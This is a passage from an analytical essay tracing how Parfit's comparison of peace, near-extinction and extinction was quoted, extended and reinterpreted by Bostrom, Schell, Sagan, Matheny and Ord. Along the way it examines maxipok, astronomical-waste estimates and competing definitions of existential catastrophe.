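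Bostrom's classes also rely on the idea of "posthumanity", by which he means a society of beings to whom technology has given much longer lives and much greater physical and mental powers. If people like us lived well on Earth for Parfit's whole billion years without becoming posthuman, Bostrom's classes would make that history a crunch, and so a disaster. In Parfit's passage, it is the kind of history that extinction would prevent. The essay *Democratising Risk* calls Bostrom's early definitions "techno-utopian", and observes that they and some close variants are still the most popular. The charge is fair against the four classes, since Bostrom builds the value of enhancement into them without arguing for it. It has less force against the definition itself, which mentions only potential, so a person who thinks that ordinary human life could fulfil our potential can accept the definition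 and reject the account of crunches.

Bostrom is more open about another assumption, that existing is not worse than not existing. He writes that if it were better not to exist, voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster. His assumption is close to the premise about a good future that Crisp doubts.

Bostrom's list of what makes existential risks special includes only one sentence on Parfit's reason for his ranking, the long future that extinction would cut off. He says that counting the welfare of future generations multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how much we discount future benefits, and he cites two works on discounting, one by the economist Thomas Schelling. The other items are practical: we cannot learn from trial and error, our institutions evolved to handle smaller dangers, and markets may undersupply safety because everyone benefits from it. Elsewhere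 in the paper he comes closer to Parfit, writing that even the world wars and the worst epidemics were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", since they did not determine the long-term fate of the species.

### The first statement of maxipok

Near the end of the 2002 paper, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb he calls *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He argues that such a disaster would be bad enough, and is likely enough, that reducing the risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. He adds that the rule is not absolute, because there are clearly other moral aims.

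Bostrom distinguishes maxipok from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Whatever we do, there is some tiny chance that humanity ends tomorrow, for example because the vacuum of space collapses into a lower energy state. The worst case is therefore always imminent extinction. Under maximin, we should choose whatever is most enjoyable if that happens, which Bostrom says means we should all start partying.

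Maxipok goes beyond Parfit's passage, which ranks outcomes but recommends no action. It also gives Bostrom a good reason to define existential disaster broadly. If only extinction counted, the rule would favour a permanent worldwide tyranny over a free society whenever the tyranny made survival slightly more likely. Under the broad definition, a permanent tyranny is not an okay outcome, because it would drastically curtail humanity's potential. But this means nobody can apply the rule without first deciding which futures would fulfil our potential. Maxipok also doesn't distinguish between okay outcomes, however much they differ.

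### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom begins with the delay in settling space and later turns to extinction. He writes that stars are burning now and that an advanced civilisation could have used their energy to support people with worthwhile lives. He estimates how many such lives we lose for each second we put off settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

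| Step | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People each star could support at once | 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ for each brain = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

Bostrom rounds the last two figures to about 10²⁹ and "over 10¹³". The number of people alive at once is about the same as the number of lives per century if a life lasts about a hundred years. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds.

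The larger figure assumes that a civilisation could surround a star with a computer capable of 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulated people would have experiences. Both claims are far from certain. Bostrom takes the first from an unpublished manuscript. Leslie thought it far from clear that computers would ever be truly conscious, and if they could not be, the larger figure would be worthless. Bostrom therefore adds the estimate for biological people, which is 10¹⁵ times smaller but still exceeds ten trillion lives per second. He calls it a weak assumption that these lives would be worth living, because people commonly think most lives are worth living even now.

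Parfit gives no number of future lives in his passage. If ten billion people lived on Earth at any time for the billion years he mentions, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ lives. Ten billion people around every star in the supercluster would make 10³⁰ lives over the same period. But the additional lives have little effect on Parfit's ranking, which depends mainly on how likely the survivors are to recover. The larger number matters more in deciding how small a reduction in risk is worth paying for.

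### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, even though these figures seem to favor speed. A delay loses only the time that passes during it, whereas an existential disaster loses everything that would have come later. He claims that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

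He gives the reason only briefly, which is that galaxies last for billions of years, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Let T be the number of years for which a civilisation could use the stars, with equal value in each year, and let p be the chance that it gets the opportunity. The expected value is then p × T. If a safer policy adds one percentage point to that chance but delays settlement by d years, the expected value becomes (p + 0.01) × (T − d). The two are equal when

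d = 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01).

If T is a billion years and the safer policy raises the chance of success from 99% to 100%, d is exactly 10 million years. If it raises the chance from 75% to 76%, d is about 13 million years. If T is several billion years, d is several times larger.

This formula does not include the number of lives, so the huge figures that open the paper do not affect its comparison between safety and speed. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth the same delay if each star supported a single person, or if humanity never left Earth and had Parfit's billion years ahead of it. The figures matter when utilitarians compare existential risk with causes such as poverty, where the gains are lives saved now.

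The formula depends on giving later years the same weight as earlier ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of about a year rather than 10 million years. Bostrom says that the waste of potential lives would still be enormous with some discounting, but his comparison between safety and speed is much more sensitive to it. Parfit's argument against discounting would have been most useful here, but Bostrom cites Brandt for the view that utilitarians commonly reject discounting.

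Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". He adds that the loss also matters to people who value things like noble character or beauty, provided that they add up value across people and over time. This condition makes the group narrower than Parfit's, because people who value Parfit's ideal goods need not add anything up. They could regret extinction as much as any utilitarian does without being moved by a count of lives per second.

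### The argument for person-affecting utilitarians

The calculation assumes that adding happy people to the world is good. Bostrom therefore gives a separate argument for utilitarians who think extinction is bad only because it makes past or present lives worse.

Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive could survive long enough to benefit from settling the stars. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people, or 240 billion years in total. He considers this loss roughly comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would not automatically come first.

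Bostrom argues that some people now alive might survive that long, thanks to life extension or very rapid technological progress. He says technology forecasts are too unreliable for us to confidently put the chance below about 1%. A 1% chance of a billion years of subjective life would be worth 10 million expected years, compared with the 40 years that extinction would take from an average person. This comparison holds only if a much longer life keeps adding value at roughly the same rate, which Bostrom thinks is possible but not certain.

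On these assumptions, extinction would be astronomically bad for living people, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to balance safety against speed, whereas someone who holds the total view should always choose safety. The argument is also weaker than the one for the total view because it needs a particular and very optimistic forecast. Since forecasting is unreliable, there is as much reason to doubt the 1% as to insist on it.

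Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support Parfit's ranking. If every living person has the same small chance of an enormously long life, a war that kills 99% of people destroys that chance for 99 times as many people as killing the last 1% would. The survivors would probably lose their chance too, because the war would set technology back. A person-affecting utilitarian could therefore agree with Bostrom that existential risk matters a great deal, and still agree with most people that the difference between peace and 99% dead is greater than the difference between 99% and 100% dead.

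### Schell and Sagan before 1984

Two well-known American writers published an idea close to Parfit's before *Reasons and Persons* appeared. In 1982, Schell wrote that the death of everyone on Earth would also cancel all future generations, a separate loss that is "in a sense even huger".

To separate the two losses, Schell imagined two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so the species dies out without anyone's life being shortened. The first is close to Parfit's 99% war, and the second has the same structure as Sidgwick's universal celibacy. Schell explained the loss through the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world" rather than by adding up happiness. This world consists of the institutions, art and knowledge that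 outlive each person and give meaning to what people do together, and extinction would destroy it.

The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many future people would never live if humanity died out. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), he reported research suggesting that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and chill much of the planet. Forty biologists who assessed the results thought that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Sagan wrote that the difference between a war that kills several hundred million people and one that kills everybody is considerably greater than the tenfold difference some people saw. If the population stayed constant for ten million years, a typical lifetime for a successful species, and each person lived about a century, some 500 trillion people were yet to come. By his calculation, this made the stakes of extinction a million times greater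 than those of the smaller war.

Sagan compared extinction with a much smaller war than Parfit did. Using Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, and assuming that humanity would certainly recover from a war that killed 99% of people, the difference between that war and extinction would be about 100,000 times as great as the difference between peace and that war. Sagan also counted the loss of culture and science, so his few sentences contain versions of both reasons that Parfit attributed to his two groups.

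The order of publication does not show who influenced whom. McMahan's paper from the spring of 1983 shows that philosophers were discussing the subject before Sagan's article and Parfit's book came out. Sagan knew of Schell's book, since he mentions it as one of the popular works that critics had labelled disreputable. Resemblance alone could suggest borrowing in either direction. For example, Mogensen writes in *Doomsday rings twice* that Parfit echoes Leslie and Sagan in his 2011 book.

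## How did Bostrom quote the passage in 2013, and how did he widen it?

Researchers on catastrophic risk were using an argument much like Parfit's before Bostrom quoted him. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even if extinction this century is very unlikely, because that value includes all future human lives. Matheny also estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause human extinction. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, link such estimates to Parfit's reasoning and list later ones for climate change and pandemics.

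A year later, Matheny came closer to Parfit's comparison in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, an essay with Ćirković and Sandberg. They write that there is a discontinuity between risks that threaten 99% of humanity and those that threaten 100%, because after any smaller disaster there is "a good chance that the species could recover". Parfit had only hinted at this premise. The essay quotes Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people but doesn't mention Parfit.

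Bostrom was revising his account in the same period. He called a 2011 draft *The concept of existential risk*, then retitled it *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* later that year. The journal Global Policy published the final version in 2013 under a milder title. His definition of existential risk had covered more than extinction since 2002, so the concept was already wider when he added Parfit's passage to it.

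### The passage as the journal printed it

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) quotes the comparison at length on pages 17 and 18, from "I believe that if we destroy mankind" to "only a fraction of a second". It omits two sentences right after Parfit's verdict, in which he says that two very different groups share his view and that both would appeal to the same fact.

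Most of the other differences between the quotation and the first printing of *Reasons and Persons* are not Bostrom's. Parfit himself introduced "as we now can" and "will be much worse" in the corrected printing. The spelling "civilisation" and the words "per cent" fit the style of a British journal. "Habitable" replaces the first printing's "inhabitable", which means the same thing.

Bostrom's 2013 paper omits sentences from Parfit's passage without an ellipsis, which is a small fault. The journal uses an ellipsis for a cut in another long quotation five pages later, so readers would assume that the Parfit quotation was complete. A version of the paper on Bostrom's website, dated 2012, has an ellipsis in the right place, so the mark was probably lost in production. Bostrom thanks Parfit, among others, for comments and discussion.

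In the book, the sentence about the Earth's next billion years states the fact both groups would rely on. Because of the cut, in the paper it directly follows "very much greater" and looks like Parfit's own reason for his verdict. This doesn't seriously distort his view, since he plainly thought the fact supported his ranking. But the quotation also stops just before he describes the two groups, so readers don't learn that one of them sees little value in the mere sum of happiness.

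A reader of the pages around the quotation could easily take Parfit for a utilitarian. One page earlier, Bostrom assumes for simplicity that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Together these assumptions amount to a simple form of the total view, which Parfit had resisted. Bostrom says he isn't trying to settle which moral theory is right.

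### The other moral grounds

Later in the paper, Bostrom turns to other moral outlooks, beginning with that of the philosopher Robert Adams. Adams thought that ethics should start from a commitment to the future of humanity as a shared "vast project". The project includes the hope for a more just society, the search for scientific and philosophical understanding, and the development of the arts. This is nearly Parfit's list of ideal goods, which is unsurprising because Adams was reviewing *Reasons and Persons*. Bostrom's readers therefore meet something like Parfit's second group, but as an alternative to utilitarianism from one of Parfit's critics.

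Adams cares about continuity, whereas Parfit's second group care most about the highest achievements, whenever these come. He compares the course of human history to a person's life, in which connection with the past matters in addition to how good each moment is. He includes in this continuity people's interest in their children and grandchildren, and their loyalty to particular traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity".

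Bostrom lists several more reasons to avoid an existential catastrophe. It would frustrate many strong preferences. Most people might come to favour preventing it if they thought about it carefully. We may owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us, and a believer might expect God to be displeased if we destroyed his creation. Bostrom also argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too. Knutzen cites this part of the paper, along with Adams, as an early suggestion that extinction would be bad because it would leave humanity's work unfinished.

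Most of these reasons count mainly against extinction. A humanity that lived comfortably on Earth for a billion years, with technology not much better than ours, would not break the chain of generations or commit genocide. It could also continue nearly everything in Adams's project. Bostrom says an existential catastrophe would either end that project or drastically limit it, but this is much clearer for extinction than for a halt in technological progress. The non-utilitarian reasons therefore support Parfit's original claim better than Bostrom's wider one.

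### In what sense the point is similar

Bostrom introduces the quotation by saying that Parfit "made a similar point" to his own, which is that existential catastrophes are especially bad because "they would destroy the future". Just before this, he shows a graph of world population over the last century, on which the Spanish flu, both world wars and the Holocaust barely register. He adds that even a sharp drop on such a graph would not convey what makes an existential catastrophe so bad. Parfit's comparison fits this well, because a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone would look almost the same on a population graph for the first few years. The difference would only show later, if the survivors recovered.

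The two points are the same for extinction. But Bostrom is writing about all existential catastrophes, including some in which nobody dies, while Parfit's passage compares only outcomes with different numbers of deaths. The passage gives a reason to think that the loss of the future matters more than the deaths. Concluding that losing the same future in another way would matter as much requires a further step, which is easier for a utilitarian than for someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake.

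### From a billion years to a number of lives

After the quotation, Bostrom supposes "with Parfit" that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. He adds an assumption of his own, that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably at any time. If each person lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

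A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so reducing existential risk by that amount would be worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom expresses this as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

Parfit compared the billion years with civilisation's past, but did not multiply them by anything. People who value ideal goods could accept his comparison but find Bostrom's total number of lives irrelevant, because it doesn't measure the best work that humanity might do.

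Bostrom then extends the count beyond Earth. He says the relevant number is how many descendants we could have in total, and gives two larger estimates.

| Future | Years of life | Lives of a century each | Value of cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ lives |
| Biological people throughout the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² | 10²⁴ lives |
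| Minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ lives |

For the second row, Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. For the third, he keeps his 2003 assumptions about computing, including 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, and also assumes that stars last five billion years on average. He calls both estimates lower bounds, though he admits that the figures for habitable planets are debatable.

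The paper contains two arithmetic errors about digital minds, neither of which weakens the argument. Bostrom equates 10⁵⁴ years of life with 10⁷¹ computer operations, but he omits the conversion from years to seconds, and the correct number is about 3 × 10⁷⁸. He also supposes that his estimate of 10⁵² lives has only a 1% chance of being correct, and says that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times as many.

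All these products assume that the long future would follow if the catastrophe in question did not happen. If other disasters would probably cut that future short anyway, the expected number of lives is much lower. In a footnote, Bostrom also warns that theories that multiply extremely small chances by enormous values have unresolved problems.

The larger figures strengthen the argument against extinction and also change the standard for a good future. Parfit's billion years on Earth contain 10¹⁶ lives. If 10³² lives were possible, that whole history would contain only one part in ten quadrillion of the lives humanity could have had. On the total view, the gap between Parfit's long history and a settled universe is vastly greater than the gap between that history and extinction. A utilitarian who reasons as Parfit did, but with Bostrom's numbers, should regard staying on Earth forever as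 almost as bad as dying out.

### The four classes

In 2013, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that originated on Earth or a drastic and irreversible loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" were new since his 2002 definition. With "premature", he excluded extinction after humanity has done most of what it could, for example when the universe runs out of usable energy. He called that outcome an existential success. With "desirable", he made explicit that not every kind of potential counts.

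He also renames the four classes and bases them on *technological maturity*, meaning capabilities that allow close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that could feasibly be achieved.

| Class | What happens | Where it fits in Parfit's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | The war that kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | The 99% war if the survivors never rebuild, and also peace if technology stops advancing for good |
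| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put this right | Nowhere |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them permanently | Nowhere |

Stagnation includes collapse without recovery, progress that levels off, and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. Bostrom thinks a civilisation would probably rebuild even after a worldwide nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail. He was less sure in 2002. Parfit's ranking depends more on recovery being likely than on any other premise, but Bostrom gives little evidence for it. He mentions some possible obstacles, such as the permanent loss of a critical resource.

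He finds endless cycles even less likely, since their cause would have to destroy civilisation every time without ever destroying the species. The chance of staying in such a cycle also shrinks with each repetition. If a civilisation had a 10% chance of escaping in each cycle, in either direction, it would have about a 0.5% chance of still being trapped after fifty cycles.

Flawed realisation has two forms. In one, humanity has the technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's examples include machine successors without consciousness, a huge population of minds much less happy than they could have been, and a population of very happy minds whose lives lack some other crucial ingredient. In the other form, things start well but are bound to fail, for instance because humanity has split into factions that can never be reunited.

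Bostrom includes subsequent ruination mainly for completeness, because the only way we could help prevent it now is by reaching maturity in good condition. He thinks its probability might be low, because a mature civilisation could survive a disaster on one of its many planets, would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and would have superintelligent advice. But if the probability is high, he overestimates what we gain by avoiding the other three classes.

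The change from "posthumanity" to technological maturity makes the scheme somewhat less partisan. A mature civilisation doesn't have to use its technologies, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy them if it chose. So a society of people much like us would not be stagnant if they could transform themselves but chose not to, though it would still be stagnant if it never gained that ability, however well its members lived. Bostrom says permanently ruling out such transformations of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe.

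The scheme also relies on an unusual meaning of "humanity", which Bostrom uses for all intelligent life that originates on Earth. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that whether and how we should prevent human extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which depends on what we value about humans. Parfit's war kills people whichever meaning we use, but in Bostrom's paper the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by something else could be extinction, flawed realisation or a great success, depending on what the replacement is like.

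### How much of the future has to be lost?

Bostrom says that the last three classes are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because they too involve a *crushing* loss across all or nearly all future generations. But he defines a crushing harm as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. If technology levels off slightly above today's level, nobody's quality of life goes down, so the loss is crushing only in comparison with a better life that nobody has yet had.

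Suppose humanity survives for a billion years and achieves 1%, 50% or 90% of its potential value. Suppose also that its full potential value is 10¹⁶ good lives, Bostrom's figure for the Earth.

| Value achieved | Value lost, in good lives | Loss compared with extinction | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (extinction now) | 10¹⁶ | – | Yes |
| 1% | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 99% as great | Yes, if nobody can put it right |
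| 50% | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Half as great | Probably not, since half is not "a small part" |
| 90% | 10¹⁵ | A tenth as great | No |

On the total view, Bostrom's claim is right about the 1% future, but this follows almost directly from his definition. He counts a future as dismally flawed only if it achieves a small part of the possible value, so any future that qualifies must lose nearly as much as extinction would. It is harder to say which real futures qualify. Some people would say that a permanent world dictatorship with healthy, fairly content subjects achieves half of the possible value, others would say 1%, and there is no agreed scale for deciding between them.

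The table also shows how much loss the definition leaves out. The 90% future loses the equivalent of 10¹⁵ lives, over a hundred thousand times the number of people alive today, but is not an existential catastrophe. The 50% future loses five times as much. If the 50% future were more than twice as likely as extinction, its expected loss would be greater. Under maxipok, the difference between these futures doesn't matter, because the only goal is to avoid existential catastrophe. If both futures count as acceptable, a 99% chance of the 50% future ranks above a 98% chance of the 90% future, although the expected value of the first is about 50% of what was possible and that of the second about 88%.

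The definition has a similar problem with duration. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* notes that "permanent" may be too strong, because it excludes a disaster that cripples civilisation for millions or even billions of years before it recovers. If humanity spent 900 million of its billion years in ruins and then recovered, it might lose about 90% of the possible value without suffering an existential catastrophe under this definition.

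There are also reasons to doubt that extinction and a future with 1% of the possible value are equally bad, even if they lose nearly the same amount of value. The 1% future contains as much good as 100 trillion good lives, about a thousand times as many as have been lived so far, and the people in it might be glad to be alive. Extinction by war kills eight billion people, most of whom want to go on living. On the total view, those deaths add less than a millionth to the loss. On a person-affecting view, they may be the only loss, and a technological plateau that harmed nobody would not be a catastrophe.

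People with other values would compare these outcomes differently. Mogensen discusses the view that humanity is worth conserving for its own sake. On that view, extinction destroys something that would survive in a stagnant future. People who think the highest achievements matter most might think little was missing from a long history on one planet, if its best science, art and justice were as good as they could be anywhere. Anyone who worries mainly about suffering would consider a permanent future full of agony worse than extinction. Bostrom mentions that his diagram of risks could be extended to "hellish" severity, but he doesn't explore it.

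People who accept Parfit's reason for his ranking have the strongest case for treating lost potential like extinction. If the last 1% of deaths matter so much because of the history that would have followed, it would be arbitrary to ignore another event that prevented the same history. Suppose the survivors of the 99% war live on as scattered bands of foragers until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Nearly everything Parfit's two groups care about would be lost, and it would be odd to say that things had turned out well because a few people always remained. This supports treating a collapse without recovery like extinction, and probably the worst permanent tyrannies too. It gives much less support to treating a happy civilisation that stays on Earth the same way.

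### Which futures count as good

Bostrom acknowledges that his concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. He says we can identify extinction and stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, but identifying flawed realisation and subsequent ruination requires a judgment about value. He compares the concept to that of democracy, since anyone can see that a black hole is not a democracy, but other cases require a view about what a democracy should be.

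Bostrom's account relies on value judgements more than he allows. Although whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity is a factual question, it is a value judgement that never reaching it would be a catastrophe. Bostrom argues that mature technology could produce outcomes of great value, such as "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". Someone who sees no value in adding lives, and who thinks that people can flourish without much longer ones, has little reason to agree. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* likewise objects that no facts could settle a dispute about what our "potential" is.

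The sentences missing from the quotation matter most here. Parfit could appeal to two groups with opposed values, even if they disagreed about what a good future would be like, because extinction would take from each group what it cares about. Once the concept includes flawed futures, the two groups may disagree about which futures are catastrophes. Classical utilitarians would consider a galaxy full of blissful minds with no science, art or justice a triumph, while those who value ideal goods would consider it a disaster. The two groups would reverse these judgments for a future in which a small, brilliant community never left Earth.

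Utilitarians may be uncomfortable with what their own view implies here. Clifton objects that a dystopia can contain more net happiness than a utopia. If so, a utilitarian would have to classify a small utopia as more flawed than such a dystopia.

One of Bostrom's replies is that many cases are not controversial. Nearly everyone would call it a dismal failure if a small population scraped a miserable living from a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lay unused. That is true, but such cases matter least in practice because nobody is tempted to aim for them, and people disagree about futures that some of them want.

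He also proposes treating doubt about values like doubt about facts. If we are unsure whether some event would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we have a reason to prevent it. This works for his example of a loss of biodiversity that has no other effects, but not for human enhancement, which he thinks might be very good and others fear would be terrible. Enhancement and a permanent ban on it might then each be an existential catastrophe, and knowing only this doesn't help anyone choose between them.

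His best reply is that we should keep our options open. We may not yet know which outcomes would be best, or even be able to imagine them. If so, it is valuable to leave our successors more knowledge, better judgment, greater ability to coordinate, more powerful technology and uncorrupted values. People who disagree about which future would be good then share a reason to avoid both extinction and any permanent regime that would prevent a change of course. This also restores some of the agreement between Parfit's two groups, since each can hope that wiser successors will adopt its view.

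But keeping options open doesn't make all four classes equally serious. Extinction permanently ends every option. A free society that had stopped advancing technologically could still debate what to value, improve its institutions and make new art, so it would retain many of the options that matter to Adams or to Parfit's second group. More technology can also remove options. Bostrom himself notes that surveillance and brain-altering drugs might make a regime impossible to overthrow. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which should keep burning fuel until it escapes the Earth's gravity instead of saving fuel to hover a little longer. The comparison is apt only if humanity has nowhere safe to stop, and people who would be content with a billion good years on Earth have reason to doubt that.

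## What does The Precipice take from Parfit, and what does it add?

Bostrom quoted Parfit's comparison with a few cuts. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) retells it in his own words for general readers and changes it. Ord knew Parfit at Oxford. The New York Review of Books reports that he studied under Parfit, and Ord calls Parfit his mentor. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020), an interview for the university's alumni, lists Ord under Balliol College and the year 2003.

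Ord mentions Parfit twice in the second chapter of *The Precipice*, which explains why existential risk matters. The main text of the introduction and first chapter does not name him.

### The comparison without peace

Ord asks readers to imagine a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, followed by a dark age lasting centuries before the survivors rebuild civilisation to its former height. He then asks how much worse a war that kills everyone would be. Either war would be the worst disaster in history. The second would kill tens of millions more people, but for Ord the crucial difference is that it would also destroy humanity's future.

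Ord leaves out Parfit's first outcome, peace, so he never claims that the step from peace to the death of 99% of people is smaller than the step from there to extinction. Most people reject that part of Parfit's comparison, but they could still agree with Ord that extinction is far worse than a disaster from which humanity recovers.

Ord also includes recovery in his scenario, whereas Parfit wrote only "may be". Parfit's ranking is most plausible if recovery is certain. The philosopher David Thorstad attributes a similar version to Parfit, in which survivors of the first of two wars would probably rebuild civilisation. Chivers, who reviewed the book for The Spectator, attributes the point to Ord. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books took all three outcomes from *Reasons and Persons*, but described the loss as one of "possible human happiness", which is the concern of only one of Parfit's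 two groups.

Parfit didn't explain why most people would disagree with him. Ord suggests this is partly because our concern doesn't grow in proportion to what is at stake. We tend to think of nuclear war as a single kind of disaster, whether it would kill millions of people or thousands of times as many and end humanity's future too. This could explain why killing 99% of people and killing 100% feel alike, but not why so many people in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues changed their answer when they learned that the survivors would have a long, good future.

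Ord mentions Parfit once more, in a short history of the subject, where he groups him with Schell and Sagan as writers who saw in the early 1980s that losing the future would matter more than the immediate deaths. But Ord traces modern thinking about existential risk to Leslie's 1996 book, which Bostrom read and built on. This fits Bostrom's early papers, which cite Leslie but not Parfit.

### Evidence for recovery

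Ord also argues outside the story that humanity could recover. He defines the collapse of civilisation as a worldwide return to life before agriculture, without writing, cities or law. This has never happened, even on a single continent. The Black Death killed up to half the people of Europe without ending civilisation there, so Ord infers that a collapse would require more than half the population to die in every region of the world.

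He thinks survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild. Separate peoples have started civilisations at least seven times. Survivors would also have advantages the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, scrap iron, stocks of coal, and the knowledge that civilisation is possible. The species would probably die out only if the largest surviving group were too small to sustain itself, and estimates of that minimum range from hundreds of people to tens of thousands. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people. Even if they were split evenly into a thousand isolated groups, each group would have 80,000 people.

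This is more evidence than Parfit or Bostrom gave for the premise the ranking most depends on. But it shows how civilisations began, not how one would restart on a damaged planet. Ord accepts that extreme climate change or an engineered plague might leave only scattered foragers.

### What Ord means by potential

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. By potential he means all the futures that remain open to us, including those that depend on things nobody has invented yet. He compares humanity to a child with a good life ahead of her, whom we should protect from accidents, trauma and lack of education so that her possibilities stay open.

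On this definition, potential can shrink but never grow, because it already includes everything humanity could ever achieve. Any loss of potential is therefore permanent, whereas Bostrom had to state permanence as a separate condition. (Ord still states this explicitly in a later paper, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he writes of "irrevocably destroying" our potential.) A dark age that ends in recovery destroys little potential, however terrible it is for the people who live through it.

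Bostrom sorted catastrophes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens afterwards. Ord sorts them by what becomes locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation stuck in "a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

| Future | Bostrom's class | Ord's classification |
|---|---|---|
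| Scattered foragers who can never rebuild | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A permanent world tyranny with mature technology | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A pleasant civilisation whose technology can never advance much further | Permanent stagnation | Most potential is lost, but none of the three kinds fits well |
| A civilisation with mature technology that never gets round to doing much good with it | Flawed realisation | A terrible outcome but not a catastrophe, since no single event caused it |

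The third row is a problem for Ord. He writes that humanity might last trillions of years and spread across billions of galaxies. If technology permanently stopped advancing, we would lose nearly all of that future, so the halt should count as an existential catastrophe by his definition. But a billion good years on Earth would hardly be a dystopia. His three kinds match what most people would consider a catastrophe better than Bostrom's four classes do, but his definition still implies Bostrom's more controversial judgement.

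Ord must mean good futures when he refers to humanity's potential, as he suggests when he writes that the aim is for our descendants to reach one of the best. If potential included all possible futures, permanently ending slavery would reduce it, and nobody would call that a loss. Applying his definition therefore requires a value judgement, as Bostrom admitted about his own.

Ord also defines humanity broadly, to include our successors and any new moral agents we might create. His reason is that humans are the only beings we know of who can judge what is right and act on it. If we fail, nothing else will steer the world towards what is best, including what is best for other animals.

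### Reasons besides the lost future

Ord's main reason for concern is the value of the future, but he gives four others.

Ord begins with people alive now. A catastrophe could kill about seven billion of them, many by starvation or disease, and preventing that matters even if we ignore future generations. Taken alone, this reason would support the majority's ranking over Parfit's.

Ord describes the lost future in a single list that includes flourishing, beauty, the greatest achievements, the most just societies and the most profound discoveries. Parfit had kept happiness and the ideal goods apart, but Ord's reader doesn't have to choose between them. In an extract in Root Quarterly's *The Long Reflection* (2020), Ord hopes for a society that is "truly just and humane", which is very close to what Parfit meant by moral progress. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks Ord is more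 comfortable with such ideals than with sums of happiness.

Ord adds an argument from the past, which Parfit's passage does not contain. He quotes Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born. When Ord told his parents that he could never repay them, they answered that such debts are passed on to one's own children rather than paid back. We might owe a similar debt to the roughly ten thousand generations before us. Ord also argues that our traditions deserve protection for their own sake, and that only a surviving humanity could make amends for past oppression or restore damaged ecosystems. Burke's partnership includes science and art, so it partly overlaps with the ideal goods, but the reason for continuing it is loyalty to those who came before rather than the expectation that the best work is still to come. That reason is closer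 to the shared project described by Adams, whom Bostrom had cited.

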